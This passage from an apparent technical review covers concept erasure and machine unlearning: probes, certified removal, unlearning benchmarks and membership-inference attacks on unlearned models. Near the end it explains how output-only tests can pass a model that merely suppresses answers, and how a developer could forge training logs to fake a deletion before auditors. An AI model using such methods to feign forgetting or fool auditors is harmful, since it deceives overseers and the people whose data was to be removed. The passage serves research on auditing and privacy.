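| 75% | 75.3 | 74.7 | 73.9 | 70.4 |
| 65% | 74.8 | 72.9 | 68.8 | 64.1 |
| 55% | 74.5 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 57.8 |

Erasing race lowers accuracy by less than one point when the data are balanced and by more than 14 points at the 80 percent setting. Some of this loss is unavoidable. If happy and sad tweets are equally common and the skew is 80 percent, then 80 percent of one group's tweets are happy and 20 percent of the other's. A classifier whose predictions are independent of race must label the same share of each group's tweets happy, so it can be right at most 70 percent of the time, even with access to the true sentiment of every tweet.

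How much other information is lost also depends on the model. When Akbari and colleagues erased gender from representations of biographies while trying to keep profession, BERT and GPT-2 lost more accuracy on profession than a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek representations lost only a little accuracy when profession labels were available during erasure. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off reflects how a particular model has entangled gender with profession, and need not reflect a link between the two in the world.

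An attack can fail even when the information is still there, as one of the researchers' own checks showed. After a single large network did the erasing, neural-network attackers performed at chance, but a support vector machine still predicted the concept with about 80 percent accuracy. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine, so they had failed earlier because they were hard to train.

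Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, give a guarantee for an idealized case. An encoder turns each representation x into an erased version z, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z and the concept label. If the decoder rebuilds x perfectly and z is independent of the concept, then z holds all the information in x apart from the concept. For the four corners, z could be x1 alone. Each class has x1 = 1 half the time, so x1 reveals nothing about Z, and the decoder can recover x2 from x1 and the label. Simai and colleagues report a better trade-off than Obliviator's without using any task labels. But they state that the guarantee covers only representations that meet both conditions, which training on a finite sample may not produce.

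### Leakage among patients with the same diagnosis

A concept can be recoverable within part of a dataset even when the representation is completely independent of it across the whole dataset. In the corner example, x1 alone gives no information about Z, but anyone who learns x2 from another source can multiply the two to recover Z.

He and colleagues studied a practical case of this using 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. In their scenario, the hospital wants to share its representations so that others can detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), but wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, because that would reveal past treatment. A pneumothorax appears in 88 percent of the images with a tube and 11 percent of those without, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. To find out what the representations add, they compared patients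 with the same diagnosis.

After LEACE, an attacker given both the representations and the diagnosis could still distinguish patients with and without a tube within the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure. A purely linear attacker reached 0.606. Two common checks did not reveal this remaining information. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting, and the best attacker who saw only the representations reached 0.804, which is lower than the diagnosis alone achieves.

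Guardedness itself causes some of this leakage. A linear score that averages 1 for patients with a pneumothorax and 0 for the rest, whether or not they have a tube, would average 0.88 among patients with a tube and 0.11 among those without. Linear guardedness requires these two averages to be equal. So the score must either stop distinguishing the diagnoses or average differently for patients with the same diagnosis depending on whether they have a tube, which reveals the tube. He and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the task and the concept are associated. They prove a similar result for full independence, so nonlinear erasure does not avoid the conflict.

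The proposed method erases the tube separately within each diagnosis, using a single edit that combines both requirements. This gives up guardedness across the whole dataset but preserves the link between tube and diagnosis, which a recipient could infer anyway. A linear pneumothorax detector had an AUROC of 0.907 on the original representations, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after the new method. The best attacker who knew the diagnosis did about equally well against both methods (0.771 after LEACE and 0.767 after the new method), because neither constrains nonlinear attackers.

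### Patients the eraser never saw

The chest X-rays also show how much a guarantee can weaken outside the fitting data when examples are scarce. Only about 100 of the images used to fit the eraser had a tube but no pneumothorax, and each representation had 768 features. Among new patients without a pneumothorax, a linear attacker scored 0.651 against the new method. When He and colleagues refitted the eraser on the representations to be released, the attacker's score fell to 0.502.

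They also give a rough formula for the AUROC that the leftover difference between class means would allow:

Φ(√((d − 1) / (2np(1 − p))))

Here d is the number of features, n the number of fitting examples, p the share that have the attribute, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. For a rare attribute, np(1 − p) is close to the number of examples that have it. With 768 features, 100 such examples give about 0.97, and 10,000 give about 0.58. These figures overstate what a real attacker would achieve, because the attacker must estimate the leftover direction from their own data. But they suggest that a hospital erasing a rare condition needs many more examples of the condition than there are features.

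### Other layers and the unchanged weights

Linear guardedness is a property of the vectors at one place in a network. If an engineer erases a concept at layer 10, the activations at layer 9 don't change, and anyone who can record them can still probe them for the concept.

Later layers can also turn a nonlinear trace back into a linear one. A common type of neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. If the four corners are the guarded activations at layer 10, a neuron at layer 11 whose weighted sum is x1 + x2 outputs 2 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other corners. A second neuron whose weighted sum is −x1 − x2 outputs 2 at (−1, −1) and 0 elsewhere. The two outputs add up to 2 when Z = 1 and 0 when Z = 0, so a linear probe at layer 11 can recover the concept perfectly.

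Concept scrubbing addresses this by erasing at every layer, but it doesn't change the original weights. The erasers are extra steps that run between the layers, so a person who has downloaded the model can leave them out. Scrubbing would not count as removing knowledge under Ren and colleagues' definition, which requires a change to the weights.

### Do networks use concepts linearly?

A defender of linear erasure can argue that only the information a network uses matters, and that networks may use most concepts linearly. One reason to expect this is that a typical neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it cannot respond to a concept that has no effect on any weighted sum.

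Some of the experiments already described support this reply. Scrubbing part-of-speech information hurt every language model tested far more than removing random directions did, and linear erasure removed most of the effect of professional stereotypes on Llama 2 7B's choice between "he" and "she". Ravfogel and colleagues' ordinary profession classifiers also leaked much less information about gender than the classifiers built to leak it.

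These results show that networks rely on linear information, but not that they rely on it alone. When the class means are equal, every weighted sum has the same average for both classes, but its distribution can still differ between them, and the two neurons at layer 11 use that difference. The kernel classifiers can't show whether networks use the remaining information, because a probe can find information that the network never uses. A direct test would erase a concept linearly, then erase what remains nonlinearly, and measure whether the second step changes the network's behaviour further.

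The reply is also of limited help when the concern is privacy, because someone who obtains a hospital's representations can train any classifier on them, regardless of how the original network used the information.

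## What does it mean to match a model retrained without the data?

Linear guardedness concerns one attribute in the vectors at one layer. Retrain equivalence concerns the whole model, which it compares with the retrained reference.

### Why the target is a distribution

*Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) opens with an email from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million people, telling researchers that some participants had withdrawn and their data could no longer be used. The paper then defines what it means to delete a record from a trained model. Let A(D) be the model that a training procedure A produces from a dataset D, and let D₋ᵢ be the dataset without record i. An operation R deletes the record exactly if, for every dataset and every record, R(D, A(D), i) has the same probability distribution as A(D₋ᵢ).

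The definition compares distributions because training is random. A neural network starts from random weights and sees its data in randomly ordered batches, and parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) points out that comparing two models' weights therefore cannot establish whether they were trained on the same data.

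Suppose training on the retain set produces model A 70 percent of the time and model B 30 percent of the time. A deletion method that always returns A is not exact, even though retraining could have produced A, because an exact method would return B 30 percent of the time. Exactness is a property of the procedure, so nobody can tell from a single model whether its deletion was exact.

Exact deletion does not guarantee privacy. Ginart and colleagues note that a program that publishes its entire dataset could support exact deletion, because it can drop a record and publish the rest. They also require that the choice of which record to delete not depend on the trained model. One of their clustering methods assigns data points at random to the leaves of a tree. An attacker who could read the assignments might request deletions only from the first leaf, leaving a lopsided tree that retraining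 would be very unlikely to produce.

### Exact deletion by sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation needed for exact deletion by preparing for it during training. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each one, and combines the models' predictions by voting. Each model trains on its shard in slices added one at a time, and the developer saves its weights before adding each slice. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the weights saved before the record's slice was added and leaving the record out.

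With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the method handled 8 deletions from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a dataset of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a harder image-classification task, the method handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast, and the ensemble's top-5 accuracy (how often the correct label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a pretrained model reduced that drop to about 2 points.

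Accuracy suffers because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. SISA also guarantees only that, after a deletion, the ensemble matches one trained by SISA without the record, not that it matches a single large model trained on all the remaining data.

The savings shrink when the deleted records are scattered. If a developer has split a million records into 20 shards and a hospital withdraws 200 at random, each shard will contain about ten of the withdrawn records, so every model needs retraining. The earliest of the ten will on average be in about the fifth of 50 slices, so retraining from the saved weights still repeats most of the work. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the records that people are most likely to withdraw, which works only if the developer can predict the requests.

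### Allowing a small difference

Most methods change a trained model without retraining any part of it, and they can at best come close to the retrained distribution. Distance between weights is a poor measure of closeness. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a linear model in which one weight is nonzero only if a particular record was in the training data. A deletion method that shrinks this weight to 0.001 gets very close to the retrained model, yet anyone who sees the nonzero weight knows that the record was there. Conversely, reordering the neurons of a network can move its weights a long way without changing any of its outputs, as Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) observe in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*.

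Ginart and colleagues proposed an approximate definition, under which the deletion method must be at most 1/δ times as likely as retraining to return a model from any given set. The bound applies in one direction only, so retraining could produce models that the deletion method never does, and an observer who saw one of them would know that the developer had retrained.

Guo and colleagues limit the difference in both directions. Let M be the model after deletion and R the retrained one. A method achieves (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every dataset, every deleted record and every set T of possible models,

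P(M ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(R ∈ T) + δ

P(R ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(M ∈ T) + δ

Here δ, unlike Ginart's, is a small allowance for cases in which the e^ε limit fails. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the removal is exact.

The inequalities come from differential privacy, a standard that limits how much any one record can affect the outcome of training. If the original training was differentially private, a developer can leave the model unchanged after a deletion request and still satisfy the definition. Guo and colleagues say that such training usually makes the model much less accurate. Bourtoule and colleagues reject this approach on principle, because the record still contributes to the model and forgetting should remove its contribution entirely.

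In 2021, Sekhari, Acharya, Kamath and Suresh defined *deletion capacity* as the number of records a developer can delete before the model becomes inaccurate. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) restates it as the largest number of deletions that keeps the model's expected loss on new data within a fixed margin of the best achievable. According to *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023), Sekhari's team proved that differentially private training has some deletion capacity but left a gap between the upper and lower bounds. Huang and Canonne report closing that gap. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) argues that these results are a reason to design methods that use the deleted records, which the differentially private approach ignores.

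### What the definition means for a tester

Suppose a tester receives either the altered model or a retrained one and has to say which it is. Whatever rule she uses, there is some set T of models for which she answers "altered". Her true-positive rate is the probability that an altered model falls in T, and her false-positive rate is the probability that a retrained one does. The first inequality therefore says that

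true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, a tester who mistakes 1 percent of retrained models for altered ones can correctly identify at most 2.718 × 0.01 + 0.001, or about 2.8 percent, of altered models. With ε = 0.1, the limit falls to about 1.2 percent.

An ε of 1 still allows a noticeable difference. If a coin flip decides which model the tester receives, she can identify it correctly up to 73 percent of the time under the two inequalities, compared with about 52.5 percent when ε is 0.1.

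The limit applies even to testers with unlimited computing power who can read every weight, because any rule they could follow corresponds to some set T. But it assumes that the tester sees only one model. Someone who kept a copy from before the deletion can compare the two versions, which may reveal what changed even when the deletion was exact.

### What certified methods assume

To certify a removal without retraining, Guo and colleagues start with linear models whose loss has a single minimum. At that minimum, the pulls of all the training examples on the weights cancel out. When one example leaves, its pull is missing, and the method estimates where the new balance lies with one step of Newton's method:

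w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Here w* is the original weight vector, Δ is the removed example's gradient (including its share of the regularization penalty), and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data.

For instance, suppose a model's only weight is the number it predicts for everyone, and its loss is the sum of squared errors on the values 2, 4 and 9. The best weight is their mean, 5. When we delete the 9, Δ is 2 × (5 − 9) = −8 and H is 2 + 2 = 4, so the new weight is 5 + (−8)/4 = 3, the mean of 2 and 4. The step is exact here because squared error is quadratic.

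For other losses, such as that of logistic regression, the step lands near the new minimum but not on it, and the leftover gradient can reveal something about the deleted example. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random linear term to the loss during the original training, large enough to hide the leftover gradient. They prove that the size of this gradient is at most

4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

where n is the number of training examples, λ the strength of regularization, C a limit on each example's gradient, and γ a limit on how fast the loss's second derivative changes. More data makes the leftover smaller, while halving λ quadruples the bound. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of deletions, so the noise can hide only so many before the developer has to retrain.

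These proofs assume a convex loss, regularization and bounded gradients. A deep network's loss is not convex, so the proofs do not cover language models. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that even for simple models, a single Newton step can be insufficient when there are many features.

The method also needs the retained data to compute H. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, studied what happens when a developer has only the trained model and the examples to forget. They prove that matching the retrained model can then be impossible, because different datasets can produce the same model but require different models after the same deletion. Suppose a model consists of the median of its training data. The datasets {1, 5, 6} and {4, 5, 6} both give 5, but after deleting the 6, the first should give 3 and the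 second 4.5. A developer who has only the 5 and the deleted 6 can't tell which answer is right. They conclude that models may need to retain more information about their training data than usual if developers want to delete this way.

### Estimating equivalence in language models

Without a certificate, researchers have to compare the altered model with a retrained one by experiment. Ren and colleagues define unlearning in language models as producing outputs close to those of the retrained model. Closeness of outputs is easier to measure than closeness of weights, but this definition permits methods that add instructions to the prompt without changing the weights. Anyone with the weights can undo these methods as easily as they can undo concept scrubbing.

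*TOFU* (2024) reduces the computation needed for the comparison by using invented authors, so a model can learn about them only from the benchmark's own questions and answers. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on all the authors and another, the retain-only model, on all except those in the forget set. They then apply an unlearning method to the first copy and compare it with the second.

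The comparison uses a *truth ratio*, which measures how plausible a model finds wrong answers relative to the right one. For a question q, with a set of wrong answers â and a reworded version ã of the right answer, the formula in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) is

truth ratio = average over â of P(â | q)^(1/|â|) ÷ P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|)

where |a| is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in an answer. The exponents stop long answers from scoring lower merely because they are long. If a model gives the right answer 0.8 per token and the wrong ones 0.08 on average, its truth ratio is 0.1. A model that never learned about the author may find all the answers about equally plausible and have a ratio near 1. A ratio of 20 would also be suspicious, because it means that the model is avoiding the right answer.

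Each question gives one ratio per model. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two models' cumulative distributions of ratios and converts it to a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This p-value is the *forget quality*, and a value close to 1 is good. *TOFU* uses ratios because raw probabilities can differ between two retain-only models that started from different random seeds.

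A high p-value is weak evidence of equivalence, since it only means that the test found no difference. With 40 questions, the largest gap must reach about 0.30 for the p-value to fall below 0.05, while with 400 questions a gap of 0.10 is enough. An altered model can therefore look better because the forget set is small. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* reports that the score also depends heavily on the wording of the reference answers. Yoon and colleagues point out that some later researchers use *TOFU* without the retain-only model, so a model that merely fails to give the right answer counts as a success.

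*MUSE* (2024), a benchmark based on books and news articles, includes a comparison with a retrained model in its measure of privacy leakage. It uses a *membership inference attack*, which tries to tell whether a text was in the training data. The attack, Min-K% Prob, looks at the tokens in a text that the model found least likely, because a model is usually less surprised by text it has seen. Its AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used for probes, shows how well it separates forgotten texts from texts the model never saw. *EvoMU* (2026) gives the score as

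PrivLeak = (AUC of altered model − AUC of retrained model) ÷ AUC of retrained model

If the attack has an AUC of 0.5 against the retrained model and 0.7 against the altered one, the score is 0.4. An AUC of 0.3 against the altered model gives −0.4, which is just as bad. Forgotten texts can stand out because the model still assigns them unusually high probability, or because unlearning has made that probability unusually low. *MUSE* reports severe privacy leakage from existing methods. The score can be noisy, and *EvoMU* notes that it may vary a lot with the sample of texts researchers choose.

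### Why average-case attacks overstated success

Min-K% Prob applies the same rule to every text, as do most attacks used to test unlearning. Hayes and colleagues showed why this is a problem. Suppose that retrained image classifiers are 98 percent confident about a typical photograph of a dog and 20 percent confident about a strange one, while models altered to forget both photographs are 90 and 40 percent confident. No single cutoff identifies the altered models on both photographs, because they are less confident than the retrained models about the typical photograph and more confident about the strange one.

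The U-LiRA attack makes a separate decision rule for each example. The attacker trains many "shadow" models, some with the example and some without it, and then applies unlearning to remove the example from the first group. For each group, the attacker fits a bell curve to the models' rescaled confidence in the example's correct label. The attacker then checks which curve makes a new model's confidence more likely.

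To test this, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on half of the 50,000 training images in the CIFAR-10 dataset. With each unlearning method, they made every classifier forget 40 different sets of 200 images from a single class, which produced 10,240 altered models per method. Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the best attack with a single rule both identified training images more than 78 percent of the time. Two methods, SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse unlearning, reduced the single-rule attack's accuracy to below 55 percent, close to guessing. SCRUB trains a model to give different outputs from the original model on the forget set and similar outputs on the retain set. ℓ1-sparse unlearning trains further on the retain set with a penalty that pushes weights toward zero. Against these two methods, U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times that of the single-rule attack.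 For example, if the single-rule attack was right 54 percent of the time, U-LiRA was right 58 to 62 percent of the time.

The difference was greater for language models. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses plus 300 of their own, made up of random strings, invented private facts and false answers. They then tried to make it forget each type. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80 percent except on the random strings. On those, the attack did worst after two epochs (passes through the data) of unlearning, but by the tenth it did as well as before unlearning, because the model now assigned the strings such low probability that the attack could identify them.

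These results are partly explained by the fact that unlearning methods are partly tuned to averages across examples. SCRUB, for example, stops when accuracy on the forget set is close to accuracy on similar images the model wasn't trained on. Since a model forgets some examples faster than others, this is too early for some and too late for others. Hayes and colleagues tried to fix this by dropping each random string from the unlearning process once the model gave it as low a probability as a model that hadn't been trained on it. The probability of many strings kept falling anyway, probably because the model was learning to assign low probability to all random strings, and U-LiRA was still right more than 75 percent of the time.

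U-LiRA can also miss a difference that exists, as some attackers on erased representations did. It models confidences as bell curves, so it can work poorly on a method that produces confidences with two peaks.

### How far current methods are from retraining

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* that U-LiRA combines two separate questions. The privacy question is whether someone with access only to the altered model can tell if it once trained on a particular example. The equivalence question is whether the altered model's answers on that example differ from those of a model that never trained on it. Unlearning can change a model's behaviour even on examples it never saw, so for the privacy question they compare forgotten examples with unseen ones using only models that have gone through unlearning. For the equivalence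 question, they compare the altered model with models that never trained on the example and never went through unlearning.

They also attack the examples that models memorize most strongly, because random samples contain few of them. On CIFAR-10, their attack, RULI, detected on average about 12 times as many forgotten images as an average-case attack at the same false-positive rate of 1 percent. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, it detected about 9 times as many.

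The table gives each attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10, with its true-positive rate at a 1 percent false-positive rate in brackets. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy and a 1 percent true-positive rate. The U-LiRA results come from Naderloui and colleagues' own implementation.

| Attack and question | ℓ1-sparse | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA, random images from one class: forgotten or never seen? | 50.2% (0.5%) | 53.8% (1.1%) |
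| RULI, memorized images: forgotten or never seen? | 54.4% (1.4%) | 65.5% (11.8%) |
| RULI, memorized and ordinary images: altered model or one that never trained on the image? | 81.1% (23.3%) | 67.4% (8.8%) |

The ℓ1-sparse method hides fairly well whether an image was in the training data, but its models are easy to distinguish from retrained ones. A developer who reported only the privacy result would give a misleading impression of how close the model was to a retrained one. Under a guarantee with ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, no attack that tries to tell the two apart could exceed 73 percent accuracy or a true-positive rate of 2.8 percent. A true-positive rate of 23.3 percent would require an ε of at least 3.1. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from a limited number of images and models, but a stronger attack could only raise it.

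Comparing overall accuracy would have missed much of this. Forget-set accuracy differed from the retrained model's by 7.5 points for SCRUB and 7.75 points for a gradient-ascent method, which trains the model to do badly on the forget set and then repairs it on the retain set. But at a 1 percent false-positive rate, RULI detected 8.5 percent of the memorized images that SCRUB was used to forget and 22.8 percent of those that gradient ascent was used to forget.

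Altered models also differed from retrained ones on the retain set, the data that was meant to be kept. On strongly memorized images in that set, the retrained CIFAR-10 model was 96.2 percent accurate, while the models from four unlearning methods averaged 64.7 percent. Hayes and colleagues found that deleting some people's data can also reduce the privacy of people whose data is kept. After one method, U-LiRA became better at identifying nearly 70 percent of the retained images they examined.

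Most of the evidence for language models comes from small ones. Naderloui and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-70m and GPT2-small, then made them forget memorized seven-token sequences. Their attack could tell the altered models from retrained ones with up to 90 percent accuracy for Pythia-70m and about 85 percent for GPT2-small. They acknowledge that the attack may be impractical for production-scale models because it requires training dozens of shadow models. Developers who avoid retraining because it is too expensive will therefore also find it hard to check how closely their altered model matches a retrained one.

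## Can the retrained model serve as the yardstick for language models?

Yoon and colleagues accept that retraining a large language model is often too expensive, but argue that this does not change what deletion means. They say researchers can use a stand-in if they state what it approximates. If the forget set entered during fine-tuning, for example, researchers can repeat only the fine-tuning without it. They can also run the comparison on a smaller model, or use a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the model saw the forget set. Other difficulties remain even when a developer has a retrained model or a good stand-in.

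### The order of training

Definitions of retrain equivalence usually treat the training data as one collection, but developers train language models in stages, for example on general text, then on following instructions, then on refusing dangerous requests. Changing the order of the stages produces a different model. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that this dependence on order makes retrain equivalence impossible for *local* unlearning methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. The simplest local method is gradient ascent on the forget set alone.

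Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0. Dataset A contains only the value 2, and dataset B contains only the value 6. Each training stage minimizes the squared error plus the squared distance from the previous weight, so the weight ends up halfway between the previous weight and the new value. Training on A and then B gives 1 and then 3.5, while training on B and then A gives 3 and then 2.5. If the developer now has to make the model forget A, the target is 3, the weight from training on B alone.

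With a step size of 0.05, gradient ascent increases each model's distance from 2 by 10 percent per step. The model that learned A last starts at 2.5 and reaches 2.97 after seven steps, which is close to the target. The model that learned A first starts at 3.5, already beyond the target, and reaches 4.92 by then. No fixed number of steps works for both models.

Yu and colleagues prove a general version for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty of this kind, in models with many weights. Let Δ₀ be the difference between the weights of the two models before unlearning, and Δₜ the difference after t steps of gradient ascent. Both models climb the same loss, so the labels of the forget set cancel when we subtract one model's update from the other's:

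Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, where M = (2η/k)XᵀX

Here X contains the k forget examples and η is the step size. Multiplying by I + M stretches the difference along the directions that the forget examples span and leaves the rest of it alone. If the data come from continuous distributions, the initial difference has some component along those directions with probability 1, and a random test set of at least k examples will register it. After an initial period, the average squared difference between the two models' test predictions is therefore at least

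c(1 + ρ)²ᵗ

where c is a positive constant that depends on the initial difference and the test set, and ρ is a weighted average of the growth rates along the stretched directions. If ρ is 0.1, this bound grows nearly sevenfold every ten steps. Eventually the two models are so far apart that at most one of them can be within a given tolerance of the retrained model.

Giving each training order its own retrained model as a target does not help in the long run, because the two targets stay the same distance apart while the two altered models keep moving further apart. A stronger objection is that the theorem applies only after enough steps, and developers stop gradient ascent early because running it for long ruins a model.

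Yu and colleagues therefore tested whether order matters within a single pass through the forget set. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with about 1 to 14 billion weights, on the same four datasets: instruction following, *TOFU*'s invented authors, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, while the other three datasets stayed in the same order. The researchers then made each model forget the refusals, using gradient ascent or one of two later methods that modify its loss function. The table shows how far gradient ascent reduced the average log-probability of the standard refusal and 20 rewordings of it. A larger number means more forgetting.

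| Model | Refusals learned first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.9 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 2.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 5.3 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | −0.9 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the model had learned the refusals last. On the largest Qwen model, gradient ascent made the refusals more likely. Damage to other abilities also depended on the order. For the two largest models, the change in accuracy on mathematics problems differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders, although the researchers had halved the step size for these models. Most of the results come from single runs. Across four random seeds on the smallest Qwen model, the spread was narrow for the first few steps and then grew.

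Training order also affected whether forgetting one wording of an answer suppressed another. In a smaller experiment, a 3-billion-weight Llama model learned two differently worded harmful answers and a refusal for each of 40 unsafe prompts, in one of six orders. Gradient ascent on one harmful wording also suppressed the other only in the two orders that began with the wording to be forgotten.

All four versions of each model in the main experiment share a retrained reference, the model trained on the other three datasets in their usual order. Yu and colleagues compare the altered models with one another but do not measure their distance from this reference, so the results show that the four versions cannot all match it, but not how close any of them comes. For the version that learned the refusals last, the reference is the checkpoint from before the final stage. A developer who had saved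 that checkpoint could satisfy retrain equivalence immediately by restoring it, even though local methods worked most slowly on this version.

The impossibility result does not cover methods that use the retain set, that prepare for deletion during training, as SISA does, or that provide a certificate under stronger assumptions about access. Many methods for language models already train on retained data, so they are not strictly local. According to Yu and colleagues, when a model has trained in stages, a method can have at most two of three properties: it works without knowing the training history, it uses only forget-set gradients, and it achieves retrain equivalence. A company that trained its own model usually has both the history and the retained data. The result is a bigger problem for someone removing material from a model that another company trained and released.

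### Noise between retrained models and the choice of questions

A developer who can produce a retrained model must still decide which inputs to compare it on and how close a match to require. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* studies both questions in 45 test cases, using nine small language models (360 million to 1.7 billion weights) with five random seeds each. The researchers continued each model's training on ordinary text mixed with eight made-up facts, four to forget and four to keep. To produce the reference model, they repeated this training without the four facts to forget. Restoring the earlier checkpoint would not have solved the task, because it would also have lost the facts to keep. They then applied several unlearning methods with different settings, which produced 820 altered models.

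The common way to compare an altered model with the reference is to measure how far their predicted probabilities diverge on the wordings used in training. Some altered models did well on this measure but still retained the facts. On paraphrases not used in training or unlearning, their loss on the supposedly forgotten facts was on average 2.82 nats (natural-log units) lower than on facts they had never been trained on. A loss 2.82 nats lower means a probability about 17 times as high. Methods that change the model's loss on chosen sentences, such as gradient ascent, tended to suppress only those sentences. Between 77 and 87 percent of the resulting models failed a statistical test for remaining knowledge on the paraphrases. Methods that edit the weights more directly removed the facts across wordings but did more damage to facts that should have been kept.

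*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* proposes a comparison that does not depend on a fixed list of answers. The unlearned and retrained models both generate text, and the comparison measures how the probabilities they assign to these samples differ. On *TOFU* and on a benchmark for image generators, methods with nearly perfect scores on the usual metrics failed this comparison, and many had moved the model further from the retrained model than it was before unlearning. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) tests the metrics themselves by checking whether they can separate versions of Llama 3.2 1B known to have the knowledge from versions known to lack it.

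The reference also varies. Among the 45 cases, it was retrained three times for one case in each of five model families. Two retrained models could differ noticeably on the same forgotten fact, even though neither had seen it. The 90th percentile of these differences was 0.93 nats in the median family and ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 across families. In the noisiest family, Qwen, two retrained models could therefore disagree about a single fact by about as much as the apparently successful altered models fell short on average. These estimates are uncertain because they rest on only three retrainings per family.

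A fixed threshold can be badly wrong if it ignores this variation. The researchers first required an altered model to pass the paraphrase test, to have a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the facts it should keep, and to come within 0.5 nats of the original model, which knew everything, after being trained on the forgotten facts again (a "round trip"). Only 3 of the 820 altered models passed, but the retrained reference also passed in only 1 of the 45 cases, so the thresholds were too strict even for correct retraining. The original model had learned the facts to be kept, yet it failed the loss requirement on them in 41 cases because models this small had not memorized them well enough.

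The obvious fix is to compare each altered model with the reference's own scores and allow a difference as large as the gap between independent retrainings. Under this rule, 38 of the 820 models passed, in 15 of the 45 cases. In those cases, the models selected by the rule were on average 0.80 nats from the reference on the paraphrases, compared with 5.17 nats for those selected by the common measure. This comparison favours the new rule, which selects for closeness on the paraphrases. The rule also makes the test easier for models whose training is noisier, and 29 of the 38 successes came from the Qwen family. With the smallest tolerance, 0.82 nats, applied to every family, only 4 models passed.

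Even a well-calibrated comparison can accept a model that has forgotten nothing. The researchers took the original model and subtracted 10 from the scores of the words that answered the forget questions. The model then almost never gave those answers, but its knowledge stayed intact. The paraphrase test alone accepted this model in 28 of the 45 cases, because it checks only for signs of remaining knowledge. Adding a requirement that the forgotten facts must not look more forgotten than in the reference caught most of these. In 12 cases, however, the penalty happened to put the loss close to the reference's, and the model passed every test that used only its outputs on a limited set of questions. A tester who could retrain the model or inspect its weights would have had a better chance of detecting the penalty.

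### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even someone who examines every weight and the full training record may be unable to confirm a deletion, because a model can reach the same weights with or without the deleted data.

A training update is the average of the updates that each example in the batch would give. Different batches can have nearly the same average. If examples were single numbers and the update were their mean, the batches {2, 4, 9} and {3, 5, 7} would both give 5. A developer asked to delete the 9 could leave the model alone and rewrite the training log to show the second batch. An auditor who recomputed the step would get the same weights. Thudi and colleagues call this replacement *forging*.

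Larger batches make it easier. If individual updates have total variance σ², the average over a batch of b examples has variance σ²/b, and the probability that it lies more than ε from the overall mean is at most

σ²/(bε²)

As the batch size b grows, nearly all batches give nearly the same update, so a developer can find a substitute for almost any of them. Auditors have to accept small errors because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware, so the substitute's update only has to match within that margin.

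Thudi and colleagues trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and chose training steps that had used a particular image. For each step, they drew many random batches without that image and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the weights after the substitute step differed from the originals by about one part in a million on their distance measure, before any hardware noise. The error also stayed below 0.0001 when they drew the substitutes from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data.

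The network was small, and the researchers forged a sample of individual steps. They acknowledge that a stricter audit might catch their attack, and that someone could then improve the forgery. Their theorem shows that almost every dataset is part of some larger dataset that a developer could forge with entirely different examples, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular dataset is easy to forge.

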